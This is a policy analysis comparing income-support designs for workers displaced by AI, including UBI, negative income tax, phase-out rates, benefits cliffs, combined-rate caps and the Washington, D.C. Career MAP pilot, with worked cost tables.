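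Even a lasting shortage doesn't necessarily make a UBI the best choice. In the scenario, 6% fewer people have jobs, so most people who would otherwise be employed still are. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion. Paying the same amount only to the roughly 10 million people who would be out of work because of AI would cost about $150 billion, not counting anyone who left a job to claim it. A guarantee with a steep phase-out would cost more than $150 billion but far less than a UBI.

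The government could also create jobs directly. Dynan and colleagues point to two public programs in the 1930s that each employed roughly 6% of the labor force. They suggest care for children and older people as a modern equivalent, because some of this work requires little training or equipment.

### If wages become a small share of income

The argument for a payment without a phase-out is stronger if AI replaces almost all human work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, study an economy in which labor's share of income falls toward zero. The most that a tax on labor can raise, as a share of output, is

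*Maximum revenue = L ÷ (1 + ε × L)*

When labor's share of output falls, discouraging work reduces output less, but taxes on wages can't finance as much support. If the elasticity of work with respect to take-home pay is 0.5, the most these taxes can raise falls from about 46% of output when labor's share is 60% to under 10% when it is 10%.

Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing consumption and giving everyone the same payment. The tax still discourages work because it reduces what wages can buy. They estimate that raising all current US tax revenue this way would take a 37.5% consumption tax. At that rate, a worker who spent all her pay would lose 27% of its purchasing power, and large universal payments would require a higher rate. Their model allows only equal payments, so it can't show whether a phased-out guarantee would do better.

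Other proposals differ mainly in where the money comes from. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) favors either a share of capital for everyone or a UBI that is funded by capital taxes and grows with capital income. Neither would shrink as a person earned more, but the analysis leaves out how people would change their work in response. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) suggests replacing payroll taxes with a consumption tax and giving some support to people without wages. Workers would keep more of each paycheck but pay more when they spent it.

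Faster growth alone may not make generous support affordable. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) simulates automation that makes the European Union's economy 12% larger. Deficits still rise by nearly 1% of output if public services keep up with demand, because income moves from wages to more lightly taxed capital. Extra benefits for displaced workers would increase the deficit further. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), a state that promises a universal income without enough tax revenue ends up with explosive debt, while states that tax adequately remain solvent.

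Labor's share of income is also far from certain to collapse. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, argues that governments should not redesign taxes on the assumption that it will. A UBI designed for an economy with almost no wages would be a poor fit for the two scenarios above, where most people still earn wages.

### Is work worth encouraging for its own sake?

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that even a large UBI would be enough to help societies adjust to mass displacement. He suggests large negative tax rates instead, to encourage work that gives people meaning or uses distinctly human talents. However, a subsidy set as a percentage of earnings would pay nothing for unpaid work. To support unpaid work, the government would have to pay by the hour or by the task and decide which activities qualified.

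In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 67% said a future in which robots did most jobs would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. When asked how people should get an income in such a future, 39% chose guaranteed public jobs and 31% chose a UBI.

Korinek and Lockwood cite research showing that support should depend on work only if work has benefits that people ignore when deciding whether to work. For example, a job might strengthen a worker's community, or give her days a structure whose value she underestimates. If she enjoys her job, she already has a reason to keep it, even at a high participation tax rate, so her enjoyment alone doesn't justify paying her to work.

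Dynan and colleagues also cite an experiment in a refugee camp, which found that employment improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone. Two-thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay. They seem to have understood the value of work well, so they needed jobs rather than stronger incentives to take them. A refugee camp is very different from an American office, but the distinction also applies to a displaced worker who can't find an opening.

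Much therefore depends on whether people can get the non-financial benefits of work elsewhere. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) explains that a UBI replaces only income, while a job guarantee makes more sense if work provides meaning that nothing else can. *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'* argues that people could in principle find most of the benefits of work elsewhere, but not the chance to contribute to society. But it defines work more broadly than paid jobs, so unpaid care or volunteering could also count.

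German evidence suggests that social expectations explain part of the harm of unemployment. Dynan and colleagues describe a study in which long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while people who retired from jobs did not. The unemployed were still without work after retiring, but nobody expected them to have a job anymore. If long-term joblessness became common and lost its stigma, a guarantee might harm people's sense of purpose less than it would today.

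## Which designs avoid high rates, and what do they cost?

Every design that lowers the effective marginal tax rate for one group gives less to people without jobs, extends benefits to higher earners, or raises the rate for someone else. Letting people keep their benefits for a while after they start work can cost less than permanently lowering the phase-out rate.

### Changing the slope

Suppose 100 displaced workers are in the program that pays $18,000 to anyone without earnings. Forty have no job, 20 earn $20,000, 20 earn $28,000 and 20 earn $50,000. The table leaves out taxes, other benefits and any change in how much people work.

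| Design | Total income at $20,000 of earnings | At $28,000 | At $50,000 | Effective marginal tax rate at $28,000 | Participation tax rate at $28,000 | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full benefit to $30,000, then nothing | $38,000 | $46,000 | $50,000 | 0%, with a cliff at $30,000 | 0% | $1.44 million |
| Full benefit to $30,000, then a 50% phase-out | $38,000 | $46,000 | $58,000 | 0% | 0% | $1.60 million |
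| 50% phase-out from the first dollar | $28,000 | $32,000 | $50,000 | 50% | 50% | $0.96 million |
| 50% phase-out after a $6,000 disregard | $31,000 | $35,000 | $50,000 | 50% | 39% | $1.08 million |
| 25% phase-out from the first dollar | $33,000 | $39,000 | $55,500 | 25% | 25% | $1.31 million |
| Benefit that never shrinks | $38,000 | $46,000 | $68,000 | 0% | 0% | $1.80 million |

A gradual phase-out can replace the cliff in two ways. If it starts at the first dollar of earnings, the program saves $480,000, but workers who were below the threshold get less. If it starts at $30,000, nobody gets less, but taxpayers spend another $160,000 on people earning $50,000, and everyone earning between $30,000 and $66,000 faces a 50% marginal rate.

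The 25% phase-out costs taxpayers $350,000 more than the 50% one, and almost a third of the extra money goes to people earning $50,000. The disregard costs $120,000 more than the 50% phase-out. It helps most with a first part-time job, but someone earning $28,000 still loses 50 cents of each extra dollar from a raise.

Beyond the Cliff's *The Challenge of Benefits Cliffs and How to Fix Them* (2025) points out that an income limit can also cancel out a disregard. SNAP ignores 20% of earnings when it sets a family's benefit but counts all earnings toward its gross income limit. If the limit also ignored that 20%, a mother of two would reach it at $44,400 of earnings instead of $35,520. She would still face a cliff, because a separate limit on net income would end her SNAP at about $37,400 of earnings, but she would lose about $125 a month instead of $163.

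### A cap on the combined rate

Beyond the Cliff, a network of governments and nonprofits, proposes that no family should lose more than 37% of extra earnings to taxes and reduced benefits, which would match the top federal income tax rate. A family of three already loses about 45% when SNAP and the EITC phase out together.

The mother earning $28,000 would face an effective marginal tax rate of 88% if she also got the new benefit, with its 50% phase-out, and SNAP counted it as income. A $5,000 raise would then leave her only about $600 better off. A 37% cap would let her keep $3,150 of the raise and would cost the government about $2,500 a year.

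The new program could not achieve this just by lowering its own phase-out rate. Even if its benefit never shrank, she would lose about 53 cents of each extra dollar she earned to payroll tax and reductions in the EITC and SNAP. Congress would have to change the older programs, or a separate fund would have to repay her for part of what she lost.

A cap also extends support to much higher incomes. At $28,000, she gets about $13,000 a year from the new benefit, SNAP and the EITC. Payroll tax takes up 7.65 points of the 37% cap, so these benefits can fall by only about 29 cents per extra dollar earned. She would keep some support until she earned about $72,000, or an even higher amount once federal income tax took up part of the cap.

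### One shared taper

A single payment could replace the new benefit, SNAP and the EITC, with one taper like the one in Britain's Universal Credit. To give the mother the same support as now both when she has no job and when she earns $28,000, the payment would have to start at about $23,100 a year and fall by 36 cents for each dollar she earned. The rates below include payroll tax but not income tax or the child tax credit.

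| Earnings | Support from the three programs | Support from one payment | Effective marginal tax rate, three programs | With one payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $23,100 | $23,100 | 27% | 44% |
| $14,000 | $20,400 | $18,000 | 27% | 44% |
| $28,000 | $13,000 | $13,000 | 88% | 44% |
| $45,000 | $2,900 | $6,900 | 29% | 44% |

The single taper halves her rate at $28,000. Part of the money comes from workers earning $14,000, who lose the extra help that the EITC gives people in low-paid jobs. Taxpayers pay the rest, including $4,000 a year for each similar parent earning $45,000. Because the family receives only one payment, one mistake can interrupt all of its support.

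### Does a universal basic income avoid the problem?

A universal basic income (UBI) never shrinks, but the tax that pays for it can reduce the reward for work just as much as a phase-out would. With a flat tax at rate t,

*Net income with a UBI = UBI + earnings − t × earnings*

*Net income with a negative income tax = earnings + (guarantee − t × earnings)*

If the guarantee equals the UBI, the two formulas give the same answer for everyone. Below the break-even income, the amount in parentheses is a payment. Above it, the amount is negative and the person pays it as tax.

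The table shows five people whose taxes exactly cover an $18,000 UBI for each of them. The tax rate is 50%.

| Earnings | UBI | Flat tax | Payment or tax under a negative income tax | Net income under either plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $18,000 | $0 | Receives $18,000 | $18,000 |
| $20,000 | $18,000 | $10,000 | Receives $8,000 | $28,000 |
| $28,000 | $18,000 | $14,000 | Receives $4,000 | $32,000 |
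| $50,000 | $18,000 | $25,000 | Pays $7,000 | $43,000 |
| $82,000 | $18,000 | $41,000 | Pays $23,000 | $59,000 |

Everyone keeps 50 cents of an extra dollar under both plans. The UBI costs $90,000 and the negative income tax costs $30,000, but the $60,000 difference is money the government sends to people and takes back from the same people in tax.

The plans still differ after a layoff, because a UBI keeps arriving, while the government has to learn that the worker's income has fallen before it can adjust a negative income tax payment. The equivalence also depends on the flat tax. If a tax on company profits paid for the UBI, the rate on wages could stay lower, and shareholders would probably bear much of the cost.

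Dynan and colleagues estimate that a $15,000 UBI would cost more than $5 trillion a year. That is nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defense and interest, yet each payment would be slightly below the poverty line for a single person.

If a flat tax applied to $20 trillion of income, raising $5 trillion would take a rate of 25% on top of existing taxes. With payroll tax and the EITC phase-out, the mother earning $28,000 would face an effective marginal tax rate of about 54%, even if she no longer received SNAP. Many people would pay back much of their UBI in tax, so the $5 trillion overstates how much income would move between people. The 25% rate better indicates the effect on work.

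Replacing existing programs with a UBI would reduce the UBI's net cost but hurt many current recipients. Dynan and colleagues cite research finding that a UBI would send a much larger share of support than existing programs do to households that have no children and no older or disabled members. The government would have to keep some of the old programs or spend far more to protect everyone who now gets more than the UBI would pay.

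### Payments that don't depend on current earnings

A program could instead pay a fixed sum based on a worker's past wages. For example, someone laid off from a $60,000 job could get 30% of her old pay for a year, or $18,000, whether or not she found work. Unlike wage insurance, the payment would not shrink when she got a raise.

The main weakness of the fixed sum is that much of the money would go to people who would have found work quickly anyway. Suppose that out of 100 workers, half would find jobs after three months and the rest after a year. A benefit that stopped when they started work would cost $1.125 million, compared with $1.8 million for the fixed sum. On the smaller budget, the fixed sum would be only $11,250 each, so people out of work all year would get $6,750 less. People with high past wages would also get the most.

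Another design lets recipients keep their benefits for a set period after they start work. If the mother kept the full $18,000 rate for six months and then moved to the 50% phase-out, she would have $39,000 in her first year at a $28,000 job instead of $32,000. Her participation tax rate that year would be 25%. Over three years, the benefit would cost $19,000, compared with $33,000 for a permanent 25% phase-out.

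However, her monthly income would fall from about $3,830 to $2,670 when the six months ended. This drop would be a new cliff, although a program could reduce the benefit in steps. The extra money would also go to people who would have taken the job without it. And if only existing recipients qualified, a worker offered a job right after her layoff might do better to claim the benefit first.

A program can also average income over a longer period. Suppose the mother starts the same job after a year without work, and her benefit depends on her income over the previous 12 months. Her benefit falls gradually from $1,500 to $333 a month, and she receives about $11,000 in benefits in the first year, as she would with the six-month rule. But averaging only delays the loss, because each dollar she earns still reduces her later payments by a total of 50 cents.

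Averaging delays support after a layoff. A worker who had earned $60,000 a year would get nothing for almost five months, because her income over the past year would still be above $36,000. After six months without work, she would get only $250 a month. To avoid this, a program could use current income after a layoff and start averaging only when she found a new job.

### Washington, D.C.'s experiment

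The Career Mobility Action Plan (Career MAP), a pilot in Washington, D.C., repays families for lost benefits. It offers five years of housing aid and career coaching to families who have experienced homelessness. If a parent's higher earnings reduce her food, cash, child care or health benefits, the program first lowers her rent. It then pays up to $10,000 a year in cash to cover losses that the lower rent does not.

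Ilin (2023), in *Mitigating Benefits Cliffs for Low-Income Families*, simulated a $5,000 raise for 2,512 families in the housing program from which Career MAP drew its participants:

| Family income | Median effective marginal tax rate without Career MAP | With Career MAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% to 149% of the poverty line | 105% to 122% | 48% to 64% |
| 175% to 199% | 80% | 75% |
| 325% to 349%, where many lose child care aid | 173% | 22% |

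Under Career MAP, the median effective marginal tax rate peaks at 75%, but some families could still lose money from a raise. In one example, a parent with a three-year-old faces a rate above 100% at $32,000 of earnings because the program doesn't replace lost school meals or the EITC.

The simulation also leaves out the $10,000 limit on cash. Without that limit, the example family could receive up to $26,647 a year in cash and rent reductions. Ilin assumes families receive every benefit they qualify for, which probably overstates both the original rates and the cost of replacing the benefits.

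So far, few participants earn enough to need this protection. APHSA's *Benefits Cliffs Resource Hub*, run by an association of state and local human services agencies, reports that 17% of participants have lost benefits because of their earnings. This group gains an average of more than $10,500 a year from the program. With about 500 participants, that comes to roughly $900,000 a year, not counting coaching and housing aid for other participants. The cost would rise if the program helped more parents into better jobs.

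The simulation can't show whether lower rates lead parents to earn more, but The Lab @ DC's *Career MAP* describes a randomized evaluation that could. The Lab, the city's research team, chose about 500 households at random from 3,300 and planned to report its first findings in late 2026. It has had trouble finding reliable earnings data, partly because the city's records cover only people who work in D.C.

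Career MAP was also hard to set up. It needed its own law and new regulations, according to APHSA's *Benefit Cliff Mitigation in the District of Columbia* (2025), and its funding moved from federal pandemic money to city money. Ilin warns that stopping the payments abruptly could seriously destabilize families.

### What states have tried

The APHSA hub includes a dashboard of measures in 11 states and Washington, D.C., with information from April 2025. In American Institutes for Research's *Mapping State Policy Strategies to Address Benefits Cliffs* (2026), the two organizations announced plans to add up to eight states and more evidence on what works. These examples come from the hub and the Atlanta Fed:

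| Place | What a family can keep | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connecticut | Child care aid above the entry limit of 60% of the state's median income | Aid stops above 85% |
| Indiana | Cash welfare, with up to $15,000 of increased earnings ignored | Further earnings count |
| Massachusetts | $200 a month after leaving cash welfare | Falls by $50 a month over four months |
| Onondaga County, New York | A payment equal to its former cash welfare for a year | Half as much for another year, then nothing |
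| Tennessee | Child care aid for up to 18 months after leaving cash welfare | Aid stops |

Massachusetts and Onondaga County reduce payments in steps, which makes their eventual loss easier to manage. Missouri passed a law in 2023 that lets families over the income limits for cash welfare and SNAP keep reduced benefits, according to *Benefits Cliff Policy Concerns*.

Most of these measures would do little for a former office worker, because they help families leaving cash welfare. There is also little evidence of their effect on work. Many of the results in the hub are states' own observations, and Vermont notes that its pilot had no comparison group. New Hampshire reports that child care enrollment rose by 65% after it raised the income limit to 85% of the state's median income. The increase shows demand for the aid, but not that parents worked more.

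### Start the slope earlier or end it later?

The main political dispute is over how to replace cliffs with gradual phase-outs. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality favors letting families keep part of their benefits at higher incomes as the benefits phase out. Bandoch and colleagues, in their American Enterprise Institute (AEI) report, object that this costs taxpayers too much and exposes more families to penalties for working or marrying. A later AEI post, *The “Upward Mobility Act” Seeks to Overcome Benefit Cliffs* (2026), adds that this approach fails to address the problem of several benefits shrinking at once.

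If the mother of two lived in a state that raised SNAP's income limit and waived the separate net income test, her benefit would shrink from $163 a month at $35,520 of earnings to zero at about $43,700. This would cost taxpayers an average of about $80 a month for each similar family with earnings in that range.

Bandoch and colleagues instead suggest phasing SNAP out before the current income limit, with a rate of 22% to 24% and fewer or no deductions. If the benefit fell by 24% of income from the first dollar, it would reach zero at $35,520 for a family of three only if the maximum benefit were cut from $808 to about $710 a month. The mother earning $28,000 would then get about $150 a month instead of $313, a loss about as large as the one she would have faced by crossing the cliff.

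The same arithmetic applies to the broader plan from Bandoch and colleagues, who give a combined phase-out rate of 30% across all benefits as an example of a reasonable rate. At that rate, if all support ended at $36,000 in earnings, a family with no earnings could receive only $10,800. If the family instead received $23,100, its support would not end until it earned $77,000. Bandoch and colleagues accept less generous support for people who can work, and say it should be temporary.

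Their plan also includes:

- checking incomes monthly or quarterly, so that benefits change almost as soon as earnings do
- charging some adults on Medicaid up to $35 per claim, with a limit of 5% of their income
- merging programs with similar purposes, such as the 15 federal food programs
- letting families apply for benefits and job training through one office, as Utah does

More frequent checks would keep a family from facing one large drop in benefits. But they would also remove the temporary protection that averaging gives someone starting a job, and workers whose pay changes often would have to report more.

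Bandoch and colleagues want Congress to let states test combined programs, without spending more, under a "superwaiver." *Beyond the Cliff* supports a similar waiver. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Upward Mobility Act of 2025* (2025) would let up to five states pool funding from programs such as SNAP, cash welfare, child care and housing aid for five years. The pool leaves out the EITC and Medicaid, so a state would still have to design its new benefit around them. LegiScan's *Upward Mobility Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the House bill was still in committee after a referral on May 20, 2026.

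In reply, CBPP's *Block-Granting Not a Solution to Benefit Cliffs* argues that pooled grants are less accountable and less responsive to need than programs like SNAP. SNAP spending rises automatically when more people qualify. The bill's grants would rise with prices instead, although states could request emergency money in a downturn. If AI caused sudden layoffs in one of the five states, the state might have to cut benefits or wait for emergency money.

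Supporters of higher SNAP limits also argue that the cost is modest. The Georgetown center puts the average benefit at $100 a month, apparently for households that qualify only because of the higher limits, and says 90% of the money goes to working families with children. Rosenbaum, Llobrera and colleagues (2026) add in *SNAP's “Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility” Supports Working Families, Older Adults, and Those Saving* that the rule behind those limits lowers administrative costs and payment errors. They reported in March 2026 that the Trump administration was preparing to propose essentially ending the rule, which would bring back the cliff at the federal limit in states that have raised theirs.

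AEI's objection is much stronger for child care than for SNAP. In the Illinois example, a family loses $25,000 of child care aid when its earnings reach about $55,000. Even with a 50% phase-out, that aid would continue until the family earned $105,000, or $155,000 with a 25% phase-out.

### How the designs compare

These ratings are for displaced workers. The cost ratings compare each design with a 50% phase-out from the first dollar.

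| Design | Incentives | Cost | Targeting | Ease of administration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% phase-out in place of a cliff | Fair: no sudden loss, but half of each raise goes | Baseline | Good | Fair: needs regular income reports |
| Slower phase-out | Good for taking a job, worse for the newly eligible | High | Fair | Fair |
| Earnings disregard | Good for part-time work, little help with later raises | Moderate | Good | Good |
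| Cap on the combined rate | Good | High | Fair | Poor: programs must share data |
| One shared taper | Fair: predictable, but still depends on the rate | Moderate | Fair | Hard to set up, easier to run |
| UBI with a flat tax | Same as a negative income tax at the same rate | Very high before tax is taken back | Poor before tax is taken back | Good |
| Fixed sum based on past wages | Very good | High | Poor: pays many who would soon find work | Good where wage records exist |
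| Benefits kept for a set period | Good at first, with a possible cliff at the end | Moderate | Fair | Fair |
| Income averaged over a year | Fair: delays the loss | Moderate after a new job | Poor just after a layoff | Fair |
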